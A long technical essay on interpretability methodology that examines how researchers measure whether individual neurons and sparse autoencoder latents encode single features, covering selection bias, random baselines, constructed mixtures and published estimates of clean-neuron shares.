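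Researchers also choose neurons that matter for a task. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a forum post about a 20-hour project on Gemma-2-2B, reports that activations often became interpretable once the analysis covered only neurons with large causal effects. Some of these neurons seemed to track an entity, a pattern not visible in the full population. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap picked for safety tasks generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Both results suggest that researchers can find useful neurons without training an SAE, but they are not evidence about typical neurons, because the selection favored neurons that were influential or easy to read.

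### Luck at the top of a ranking

When scores are noisy, the top-ranked neurons look cleaner than they are. Suppose 10,000 neurons all have a true score of 0.40, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The ten highest measured scores will average about 0.74.

Real neurons do differ, so part of a high score is usually genuine. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a neuron's true score is

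expected true score = average + reliability × (measured score − average)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between neurons. If the true scores in the example also had a standard deviation of 0.10, reliability would be 0.5, and half of each neuron's apparent lead would be luck.

| 10,000 neurons, average score 0.40 | Top ten, as measured | Same ten, on new inputs |
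|---|---|---|
| All equally clean | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| True scores vary as much as the errors | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Reliability can be much lower than 0.5. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the activating examples, the reliability of detection scores on Pythia-160M was 0.18. At that reliability, a latent that scored 0.20 above average on one draw would be expected to score about 0.04 above average on the next.

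Researchers can avoid inflated scores by choosing neurons on one set of inputs and scoring them on another. Errors on the second set are independent of the choice, so they are as likely to lower a score as to raise it. This works only if researchers report the second score whatever it is. If they use the second set to choose neurons again, they need a third set for scoring.

Testing a neuron on new inputs from the same source removes the effect of luck on its score, but not the effect of flaws in the metric or the dataset. Shone and Dunlap say that one reason researchers moved away from neurons was the finding that explanations change with the dataset. Inputs from a different source are therefore a stricter test.

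In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, to pick two neurons in the same layer of Pythia-6.9B. A language model had labelled the top passages of both as related to JavaScript. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a separate collection of code in six programming languages. The first neuron achieved an F1 of 0.98. The second achieved 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, and often picked other web code such as PHP. A researcher who had read only the top passages from the Pile could have called both neurons JavaScript detectors.

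### Neurons that recur across networks

Dravid and colleagues had also found the more accurate JavaScript neuron in a second model. They find such neurons, which they call Rosetta Neurons, by running two separately trained models on the same inputs and calculating the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They keep a pair if each neuron is the other's best match. The method needs no labels or descriptions, so it can find candidates for clean neurons without anyone first deciding what to look for.

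Larger models have more recurring neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The number grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. The most controlled comparison used pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed:

| Neurons in the model | Recurring neurons | Share |
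|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 517 | 17% |
| 12,288 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 98,304 | 5,178 | 5% |

Few of these matches are likely to be accidental. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other's, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

They then compared the recurring neurons with the others. In language models, they measured selectivity by the kurtosis of each neuron's effects on the vocabulary. Average kurtosis rose with model size for recurring neurons and stayed near that of a normal distribution for the rest. In vision models, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each neuron's top 20 images showed a single feature. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size among recurring neurons and fell among the others.

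Their explanation is that a network has a limited budget for keeping features separate. Let feature *r* be the *r*-th most important, with importance *r*^(−β) for some β above 1, and let *s*ᵣ measure how far it dominates its best neuron. A network with *N* neurons then maximizes

Σ *r*^(−β) log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that each further improvement in a feature's separation is worth less than the last. The solution gives the most important features clean neurons and leaves the rest mixed. The number of features above any fixed level of cleanness grows as *N*^(1/β), which is slower than *N*, while the features already above it get cleaner. Clean neurons recur because the same feature dominates them in both models, whereas each network mixes the remaining features in its own way. The argument assumes superposition, so the fit to the data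 is not an independent test of it.

Part of the rise in selectivity could come from the matching, because keeping 5% of neurons is a stricter filter than keeping 17%. If cleanness followed the same bell curve in every model and matching kept the cleanest neurons, the average for recurring neurons would rise from 1.5 to 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The average for the remaining neurons would also rise slightly. But in the vision models, the share of remaining neurons that GPT-5.4 judged clean fell, so the stricter filter can't explain the whole pattern.

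DINOv3 is an exception and shows no clear trend in the number of recurring neurons, perhaps because its training pushes intermediate representations to resemble those from earlier in training.

Recurring neurons are good candidates for clean neurons, and they matter to the network. Dravid and colleagues switched off all 2,672 of them in a version of Pythia with 36,864 neurons, which harmed its predictions much more than switching off the same number of other neurons from the same layers. But recurring neurons don't represent the average neuron well, and they make up just 5% of neurons in the largest model in the table.

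### Rankings for a concept

Many studies rank neurons by how relevant they are to a concept, such as grammatical tense, and then train a probe on the top few. If the probe predicts the concept well, they conclude that the ranking found the right neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identifies two problems with this method. The paper studies multilingual BERT, an older language model, and treats the 768 coordinates of the model's word vectors as neurons.

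The first problem with the test is that its result depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov combined two kinds of probe with three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random order. In almost half of 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the rest, one probe could do better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own top neurons. This was partly because one of the probes tended to memorize the words' labels.

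Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, found that the choice of neurons can matter surprisingly little. In BERT, a probe for parts of speech had an accuracy of 0.81 with 30 random neurons and 0.92 with 100. With the same numbers of neurons chosen by the best ranking, accuracy was 0.95 and 0.98. High accuracy from 100 selected neurons is therefore weak evidence that they were well chosen.

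The second problem is that a neuron can carry information that the model doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model used the top-ranked neurons by shifting their values towards their average for a different label, then checking whether the predicted word changed only in that respect, for example from "sleeps" to "slept". The simplest ranking, based on the difference between a neuron's average activations for different labels, found the most heavily used neurons, even though it usually did worse in the probe test.

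When Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 neurons to change grammatical gender in Spanish, 49% of predictions became wrong. The right word with the wrong gender made up 37% of predictions, and the other 12% were different errors, which suggests that the neurons also carried information other than gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors in only 1% of predictions, so an ablation would have made them look unimportant.

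Fan and colleagues propose choosing neurons on which several ranking methods agree. They report that the best methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but that agreement across all the methods was lower. Ranking by difference in averages had the highest average overlap with the other methods, with a Jaccard index of 0.27, compared with 0.02 for random selection. Agreement is also imperfect evidence that the model uses a neuron, because two methods that both select for large differences between labels will tend to pick the same neurons whether or not the model uses them.

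### Which units to leave out

Some units can't get a meaningful monosemanticity score (MS). MS is undefined for a silent unit because rescaling divides by the difference between its highest and lowest activations, which is zero. It is also undefined for a unit that fires on only one image, because no two images both activate it. If a unit fires on only two images, its MS is the similarity of those two images.

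A neuron that fires on every input in the dataset can't be judged by which inputs make it fire. Variation in its activation may still carry information, so examining its unusually high and low values is better than dropping it.

A minimum firing count protects against neurons that look clean only because they fired on too few inputs. Suppose a neuron responds equally often to two unrelated features. If it fires on five inputs, there is about a 6% chance that all five show the same feature. Among 10,000 such neurons, about 625 would look clean. With ten firings each, about 20 would.

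The rarer a neuron's second feature is, the more firings a researcher needs to inspect to find it. For a 95% chance of seeing the feature at least once, a researcher needs 29 firings if it accounts for one in ten, and 149 if it accounts for one in fifty.

However, a minimum activation count also removes detectors of rare features, which may be among the cleanest units. It can also bias comparisons between SAE latents and native neurons, because the latents usually fire less often. A better approach, where possible, is to run more inputs until the rare units have fired often enough.

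Excluding neurons also changes what a percentage means. If 3,000 of a layer's 10,000 neurons are silent and 2,800 of the other 7,000 pass a test, the share of clean neurons is 40% of those scored but 28% of the layer. An experiment's design can exclude neurons too. Tigges and colleagues tested the effect of removing weak activations in a model that routes each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that they did not modify an expert that processes every token, so the result covers only neurons in the routed experts.

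### Which activations to look at

Researchers usually look at the inputs that activate a neuron most, which tends to make neurons look clean. When Dravid and colleagues increased the number of top images they showed GPT-5.4 from 2 to 50, it judged fewer neurons monosemantic, though the results began to level off at around 20. The gap between recurring neurons and the others stayed about the same. A comparison between two groups can therefore remain stable even when each group's percentage depends on the number of images shown.

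Suppose that a neuron fires on 1,000 inputs. Fifty are strong activations of 1.0, all on birds. The other 950 are weak activations of 0.1, half of them on birds and half on unrelated things. The share of birds depends on how the researcher samples:

| Inputs examined | Share showing birds |
|---|---|
| Top 20 | 100% |
| Equal numbers of strong and weak activations | 75% |
| All activations, weighted by strength | 67% |
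| Random activations | 53% |

All the figures are correct, but they measure different things. The last is the probability that the input shows a bird when the neuron fires. If weak activations barely affect the network, the first is more relevant to the network's behavior. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in their model have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Giving strong activations more weight is therefore reasonable, but researchers should still examine the weak ones and report them separately.

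Cammarata acknowledges in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the share of neurons with one job depends heavily on how far the inspection extends into weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages. Cammarata finds that weak activations mostly add related things like these. If so, whether the neuron counts as encoding a single feature depends on how broad a feature can be.

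Percentiles are a common way to define activation levels, but they work poorly for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one token in 1,000, the top 3% of tokens includes 29 on which it doesn't fire for every one on which it does. Levels based on a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation avoid this problem, but a single extreme activation can shift them all. A reasonable compromise is to take only the inputs on which the neuron fires and divide them into equal groups.

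Neurons whose activations can be negative need a separate sample for each pole, one of positive activations and one of negative. The John neuron in Llama contributes "John" through its negative activations, so a list of its highest activations would miss this role. A study should also state whether it counts poles or neurons, because a neuron with two clean but unrelated poles is still entangled.

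### A procedure for estimating the share of clean neurons

The following procedure avoids most of these problems:

1. Define the population before scoring anything, and record how many units are silent, always on or too rarely active to judge.
2. Divide the neurons into groups (strata) by layer and firing rate, and draw a random sample from each. Weight the results by the size of each group, so that a small layer doesn't count as much as a large one.
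3. Use one set of inputs to describe the neurons and another to score them. If possible, add a third set from a different source.
4. For each pole, sample inputs from every activation level, including inputs on which the neuron is silent. Report the result for each level.
5. Score random directions from the same layers in the same way, without telling the judge which units are neurons.
6. Report the full distribution of scores and the margin of error.

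Random directions show how easily a unit can pass the test. If 60% of neurons pass but so do 50% of random directions, most of the neurons' success comes from a lenient test or from structure that any direction would pick up. A random mixture of neurons is usually active on far more inputs than one neuron, which puts it at a disadvantage on any metric that favors rare firing. Setting a threshold for each direction so that it fires as often as the neuron it is compared with removes this disadvantage. A study that presents its ten best neurons should compare them with the ten best from an equal number of random directions, also scored on new inputs.

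## Do the measures separate isolated neurons from entangled ones?

Neurons A, B and C make a simple first test because their features are known. A fires only on birds, B fires on two birds and two cars, and C fires strongly on birds and weakly on most of the other images. The table lists their scores, and a higher score means a cleaner neuron in every row except two-cluster polysemanticity.

| Measure | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
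|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the embedding, all pairs | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Mean similarity of top four images | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| MS | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Two-cluster polysemanticity (lower is cleaner) | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Tversky score | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Kurtosis | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| Class selectivity | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, best label | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
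| Precision, threshold 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision, threshold 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Best description naming one subject | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Best description of any kind | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Causal scrubbing, claim about birds | 97% | 0% | 92% |
| Ablation specificity, assumed effects | 40 | 30 | 40 or 32.5 |

B scores as the least clean in twelve of the fourteen rows. Kurtosis can't distinguish B from A because it uses only the activation values, which are the same for both. The description score can't distinguish them either if the description may contain an "or".

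In five rows, C scores exactly the same as A, because those measures discard weak activations or, in the case of AUROC, use only the order of the activations. C scores well below A on MS, class selectivity and precision at the lower threshold. Before choosing a measure, a researcher therefore has to decide whether weak activations count.

B is also an easy case because it has only two features, they are about equally strong, and both appear in the data. A measure that passes this test could still fail on a neuron with a weaker or rarer second feature.

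### Toy networks with known features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on artificial data with 512 features. A fixed random matrix squeezed the features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the features from those numbers. Since the researchers had created the features, they could switch on one at a time and record how strongly each neuron responded. A neuron's score is its strongest response divided by the sum of its responses:

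*r* = maxⱼ *h*(*F*ⱼ) / Σⱼ max(0, *h*(*F*ⱼ))

where *F*ⱼ is an input containing only feature *j* and *h* is the neuron's activation. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero for silent neurons.)

A neuron scores 1 if it responds to only one feature and 0.5 if it responds equally to two. The ratio is very sensitive to faint responses. If a neuron responds to one feature at a strength of 1 and to each of the other 511 features at 0.01, it scores only 0.16.

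In one network with 1,024 neurons, the scores had a sharp spike at exactly 1. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, though they say the exact threshold is arbitrary. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases (the constants added to their weighted sums), while the most entangled neurons had positive ones. The score doesn't use the bias directly, so this suggests that the two groups really differ.

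Networks with the same loss had very different numbers of clean neurons, depending on the learning rate. In the cleanest network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one clean neuron and five had two.

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) used a more lenient score in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*. They trained networks on inputs from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct output. They scored each neuron by dividing its average squared activation on its own cluster by the sum of its averages for all 25. A neuron that fires equally on every cluster scores 0.04, and they counted neurons scoring above ½ as clean.

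We can apply both scores to the example neurons by treating birds, cars and food as the features:

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest response / sum of responses | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Same ratio with squared activations | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

Squaring shrinks the contribution of C's weak activations, so C looks much cleaner. But B also passes the ½ cutoff, even though it fires on both birds and cars. A score above ½ shows that one feature accounts for most of a neuron's activity, but the neuron may still encode other features.

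Abedsoltan and colleagues also checked whether each neuron's weights lined up with the directions that matter for a single cluster. Such alignment did not guarantee that the neuron fired mainly on that cluster:

| Activation function | Active neurons with aligned weights | Share of these scoring above ½ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 72% |

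This is probably because the coordinate that determines the output in one cluster varies just as much in the other 24. A neuron that reads this coordinate will fire on those clusters too, unless its bias or another weight keeps it inactive. GELU networks have the most specialized neurons when judged by weights, but those neurons are the least exclusive when judged by activity. So researchers can disagree about how many neurons are clean even when they know the true structure of the data.

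### Feature capacity

Toy networks also allow a measure of how much room each feature gets. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* defines the capacity of feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (**w**ᵢ · **w**ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²

where **w**ᵢ is the direction that represents feature *i*. The sum includes the feature itself, so capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and falls as they overlap. Two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions have a capacity of ½ each. Five features arranged in a pentagon have 0.4 each, for a total of 2, which is the number of dimensions available.

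Capacity measures superposition, so it can't replace a score for neurons. Rotating two features' directions away from their neurons entangles both neurons but leaves each feature with a capacity of 1. Conversely, if a ReLU neuron receives the first feature minus the second, it fires when only the first is present but not when only the second is. Its ratio is therefore a perfect 1, even though both features have a capacity of ½.

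### Constructing entangled units

Nobody has a complete list of features for a real network, but researchers can still create units that are certainly more mixed than others. They can add the activations of two clean units that detect unrelated things and score the sum as if it were one unit. A useful measure should score the sum lower than either original unit.

Klindt and colleagues give the reasoning in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They assume that a true feature is more interpretable than a combination of two. If *I* is a measure that gives every true feature the maximum score of 1, then for two different features *g*₁ and *g*₂,

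*I*(*a g*₁ + *b g*₂) < 1

when *a* and *b* are not zero. Mixing features would then lower a layer's average score, while reordering its neurons would leave the average unchanged. This is an assumption about how a good measure behaves, and each measure has to be tested against it. It is also doubtful for related features. Adding a detector for left-facing dogs to one for right-facing dogs gives a dog detector, which may be just as easy to understand.

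To see how the test works, take neuron A and add a car detector with activations of 0.9 and 0.7 on the two cars, first at half strength and then at full strength:

| Measure | A alone | A + half-strength cars | A + full-strength cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of top four images | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| MS | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| AUROC, best label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Kurtosis | 1.13 | 1.64 | 2.17 |

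The car detector doesn't affect top-image similarity or AUROC until it reaches about 78% strength, when its responses to cars rival the weakest responses to birds. MS falls steadily, but kurtosis rises, partly because the example is so small that the mixed unit fires on most of the images. With two rare, equally common features, mixing would roughly halve kurtosis.

Varying the second feature's strength is also useful in real networks, because it shows how faint that feature can be before a measure fails to detect it. The two units should have similar maximum activations, or the stronger one will dominate the mixture. Researchers should score the units on inputs that weren't used to select them, and should account for firing rate, since a mixture fires more often than either of its parts.

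A researcher can also do the reverse and split a neuron that is already entangled. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron in a vision model into parts whose outputs add up exactly to the neuron's value before its activation function. It calculates Foote's neuron embedding (each incoming value times its weight) for the inputs that activate the neuron most, clusters these embeddings, and creates one part for each cluster. Each incoming weight goes entirely to one part if that part's cluster clearly relies on it most. If several clusters rely on it, or none stands out, the parts share it.

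The parts are a realistic test of a measure because the network itself mixed them. But the method can also split a clean neuron, such as a dog detector that gets its input from separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads. A split therefore doesn't prove that the original neuron was entangled, so constructed mixtures are the safer control.

Description-based scores can also be tested on features whose correct explanation is known. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* used 80 synthetic features, each with a correct explanation and a wrong one that swapped what activates it strongly with what activates it moderately. The equivalent for neuron C would be an explanation that it fires strongly on cars and weakly on birds. The paper's own method has a language model use the explanation to rank one weak, one medium and one strong example. It scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features.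 Predicting activations on a fixed scale did so for 67. Methods that test only whether the unit fires did so for at most 22, because both explanations name the same triggers.

### Shared spelling can look like entanglement

Constructed mixtures test whether a measure notices entanglement that is really there. A measure can also report entanglement that isn't. Ait Hou and Hwa studied this problem using 407 English words with at least two distinct meanings, in sentences that human annotators had labelled with the intended sense. They compared the network's activations on pairs of sentences of four kinds:

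| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models, a shared word made activations more similar than a shared meaning did. In LLaMA-2-70B, for example, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. In GPT-2, the gap narrowed in later layers, after more of the network had processed the context.

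They then looked for form detectors, individual neurons in GPT-2 that fire reliably on one word and much less on others. For each one, they measured the difference between its average activations for the word's two senses, in standard deviations. They called a neuron blind to sense if the difference was below 0.5 and selective if it was above 2. They found that 67.3% of the form detectors were blind and only 0.1% were selective.

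The true share of blind neurons could well be higher, because with about ten sentences per sense, chance alone would push roughly three in ten completely blind neurons above the 0.5 cutoff.

A neuron that responds to the word "bank" has one simple trigger, and a label or description that names the word would show this. A measure that counts unrelated meanings would still classify the neuron as entangled, and a measure based on a reference embedding that groups text by subject probably would too. The neuron may be unhelpful to someone who wants a neuron for finance, but that is because it encodes a different feature, not because it is entangled.

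Adjusting for form detectors seems to change only a small share of existing classifications. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard entanglement score this way, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2 were no longer flagged, and the average across layers was 10.4%. They consider this a conservative estimate because they adjusted for only the top 50 detectors per word.

The same problem appears in SAEs. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the latents active on these words responded about equally to both senses, and an SAE with four times as many latents did no better. But not all of these latents detect spelling. One responds to 232 different words regardless of sense, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. A latent that responds equally to both senses of a word may therefore encode the word's spelling or something much vaguer.

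### Untrained networks can score well

Researchers usually take a high average score as a sign that an SAE has found features the network learned. If they are right, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each normal model and on versions with random weights. As a control, they also replaced each token's input vector with new random noise every time the token appeared.

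They drew 100 latents from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing (predicting which highlighted tokens activate a latent). In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

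One possible explanation is that text is already made of sparse, recognizable pieces, and random weights don't destroy them. If an input vector is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same few features in new directions, and an SAE may be able to find those directions. Heap and colleagues tested this explanation in toy models and found some support for it, and for the idea that random networks make their inputs sparser.

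The latents of trained and random models did differ in the entropy of their activation across tokens. This entropy is zero if a latent fires on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so many of their latents responded to just one or a few tokens.

A latent that fires only on the word "the" may be clean, so a high score for it may be correct. But the score isn't evidence that the network learned something interesting. This matters less in a study of whether individual neurons are isolated than in a study of what a network has learned, though both should report the score of a random network.

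Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but restricted what the SAE could learn. One version had random latent directions that never changed. Another had fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine the inputs on which a latent fires, and a third could adjust its directions only slightly. On language models, these restricted SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

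| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated description score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labelled concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The directions in the third version could move by up to 37 degrees, which is more than "slightly" and leaves considerable room to learn. When only the directions are fixed, the SAE can still learn when each latent should fire. The restricted latents may therefore be cleaner than the word "random" suggests. Even so, a difference of 0.03 between two SAE designs means little if restricting most of the learning lowers the score by no more than that.

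A comparison in vision is more worrying for MS. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with purely random activations, on one dataset of bird photographs and one of everyday scenes. Average MS changed little across the three conditions on both datasets. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which is based on decision trees, failed to separate them on the birds but not on the scenes. An untrained SAE may have some clean latents by luck, but units that fire at random have no feature, so a measure of cleanness should separate them from trained ones.

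This means that a layer's average MS needs a random baseline from the same images and encoder. The result is compatible with the human study by Pach and colleagues, in which people's judgments about pairs of units matched MS when the two scores were far apart. An average over all latents can hide differences between individual ones, and photographs of birds all resemble one another.

Two measures did pass in the tests by Klotz and colleagues. One matches latents to human labels using F1. The other tests whether the latents matched to an attribute switch on or off as they should when a photograph is edited to change only that attribute, such as a bird's breast going from plain to spotted. Its score dropped to nearly zero for both the untrained SAE and the random activations.

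### Two groups or a continuum?

If neurons fell into two well-separated groups, any cutoff between them would give about the same answer. Jermyn and colleagues' cleanest network comes close to this. At a cutoff of 0.999, all but four features had a clean neuron, and lowering the cutoff to 0.9 would give those four one too. The network also had neurons in a transition region, but they had small weights and contributed little to the output.

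Theory predicts that the middle ground can be larger. In the simple model studied in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, the most important features get a full dimension each and the least important get nothing. The features in between share. If λ is the importance at which a feature earns its own dimension and *k* is the kurtosis of the inputs, a feature of importance *v* shares when

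2λ/(*k* − 1) < *v* < λ

Features don't share neurons when their kurtosis is 3 or less. At a kurtosis of 9, they share neurons across a fourfold range of importance, and at 101, across a fiftyfold range. Features in language are often very sparse, which gives them high kurtosis, so we should expect many intermediate cases there. Elhage and colleagues also note that clean and entangled neurons often occur in the same layer of real networks.

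The distribution of measured scores isn't enough to show whether isolated and entangled neurons form separate groups. Suppose half the neurons have a true score of 0.3 and the other half 0.7. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, the two groups merge into a single peak. A measure can also create a group that isn't there. Fereidouni and colleagues' separability score gives a 1 to every unit active for only one concept, which could produce a spike at 1 even if the units vary smoothly.

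When scores form a continuum, the share of clean neurons depends heavily on the cutoff. In the study by Pach and colleagues, the latents of a typical SAE had an average MS of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19. If the scores followed a bell curve, 36% of latents would pass a cutoff of 0.3, 19% would pass 0.4 and 8% would pass 0.5. The result also depends on the inputs, the procedure and the level of detail, which is why Dravid and colleagues avoid treating monosemanticity as a fixed formal property.

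Controls can give a cutoff a clearer meaning. A researcher can score a set of clean units and a set of constructed mixtures, and record what share of each passes. The share of clean neurons in the layer can then be estimated as

share clean = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *p* is the share of the layer's neurons that pass, *s* is the share of clean controls that pass and *f* is the share of mixtures that pass. For example, if 45% of neurons pass, along with 90% of clean controls and 30% of mixtures, the estimate is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. A stricter cutoff would lower all three numbers, but the estimate should stay roughly the same.

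This correction depends on the quality of the controls. Equal mixtures of two features are probably easier to detect than natural entanglement, which would make *f* too low and the estimate too high. Selecting the clean controls is also a problem, because selecting them by the same score would guarantee that they pass.

### Which measures to combine

Requiring a neuron to pass two measures helps only if the measures make different mistakes. Suppose each measure wrongly passes 30% of entangled neurons. If their errors are independent, only 9% pass both, but if they wrongly pass the same neurons, 30% still do. Requiring both can also reject more clean neurons. If each measure passes 90% of clean neurons and the errors are independent, only 81% pass both.

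| Measure | Clean neurons it tends to fail | Entangled neurons it tends to pass |
|---|---|---|
| MS | Those for features the encoder ignores, such as curves | Those for features the encoder places together |
| Tversky score | Those for features that occur in many contexts, such as red | Those for features that share a context, such as snow and skis |
| Precision against labels | Those with no matching label | Those whose second feature is missing from the data |
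| Description score | Those that are hard to put into words | Those with an accurate description containing "or" |
| Ablation specificity | Those with a duplicate elsewhere | Those whose second role affects no tested concept |

MS, top-image similarity and SemanticLens's clarity are a poor combination when they use the same encoder. The Tversky score looks like a better measure to combine with MS because it needs neither labels nor an embedding, as *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* points out. But both MS and the Tversky score would give a low score to a good curve detector, and when they agree on an SAE's latents, the agreement is partly by construction.

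MS and precision complement each other better. Precision measured with a label for curves can correct a low MS for the curve detector, and the encoder used for MS may reveal a second feature that nobody labelled. Ablation adds evidence about what the neuron does, which scores based on its inputs can't provide. The image-editing test also adds information that label matching doesn't provide. In the experiments by Klotz and colleagues, larger SAEs often matched the labels for everyday scenes better but responded less reliably when an object was removed. Some of their latents may have been responding to things that usually appear alongside the object.

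How the scores are combined also matters. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, multiply three scores for a neuron's top 50 image patches. The first measures how well the patches separate into clusters, the second how well the clusters match class labels, and the third how clearly each cluster matches one written concept. They compare each score with the score expected by chance and convert it to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. Because the scores are multiplied, a neuron needs a high value on all three to count as strongly entangled.

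The comparison with chance doesn't work for the first score. To simulate patches with no cluster structure, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the patch vectors together, but this leaves the distances between them, and therefore the clusters, unchanged. This part of the index should then be about 0.5 for every neuron, apart from randomness in the clustering. Shuffling each coordinate separately across patches would break up the clusters and give a real baseline.

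The three scores also share many errors because they all start from the same CLIP vectors and clusters. A clean dog detector could score poorly on all three if its top patches clustered by breed, since each breed has its own label and name.

Researchers can use constructed mixtures to check whether two measures are worth combining, by counting how many mixtures each measure wrongly passes and how many both wrongly pass. If each measure passes 30% of the mixtures and both pass the same 28%, the second measure adds almost nothing, even if its formula is very different.

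## Why estimates of the share of clean neurons run from 2 to 90 percent

In 2023, two teams studying language models could make sense of very few of the neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started one of those projects, estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in a current model have one main function. Both the models and the way researchers inspected them changed a great deal in those three years.

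### The 2023 figures

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One member of the team scored a mixture of neurons and SAE latents from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. A unit scored well if the annotator had a confident, specific explanation that fitted both its activations and its effects on the output. The median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator could not even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12.

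The sampling was demanding because the team divided each unit's activations into 11 equal bands between zero and the maximum and drew examples evenly from all of them. The sample was small (412 bands from 162 units), but chance is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

In the other project, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of them, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

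Anthropic's figure is the score of a typical neuron across its whole range of activation, and OpenAI's 1.7% is the share of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well in a sentence or so. Neither is an estimate of the share of clean neurons. OpenAI found that the method worked less well on larger models and that changing a model's activation function could raise the scores, so the 1.7% depends on GPT-4, the network it described and the cutoff for a good description.

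### Ninety percent of poles

Cammarata's percentages come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

He calls his explanation for the offshoots recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing extends to neighboring things, and from those to others. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it entangled. Under superposition, by contrast, a network puts features together because they rarely interfere, so one feature need not have led to the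 other.

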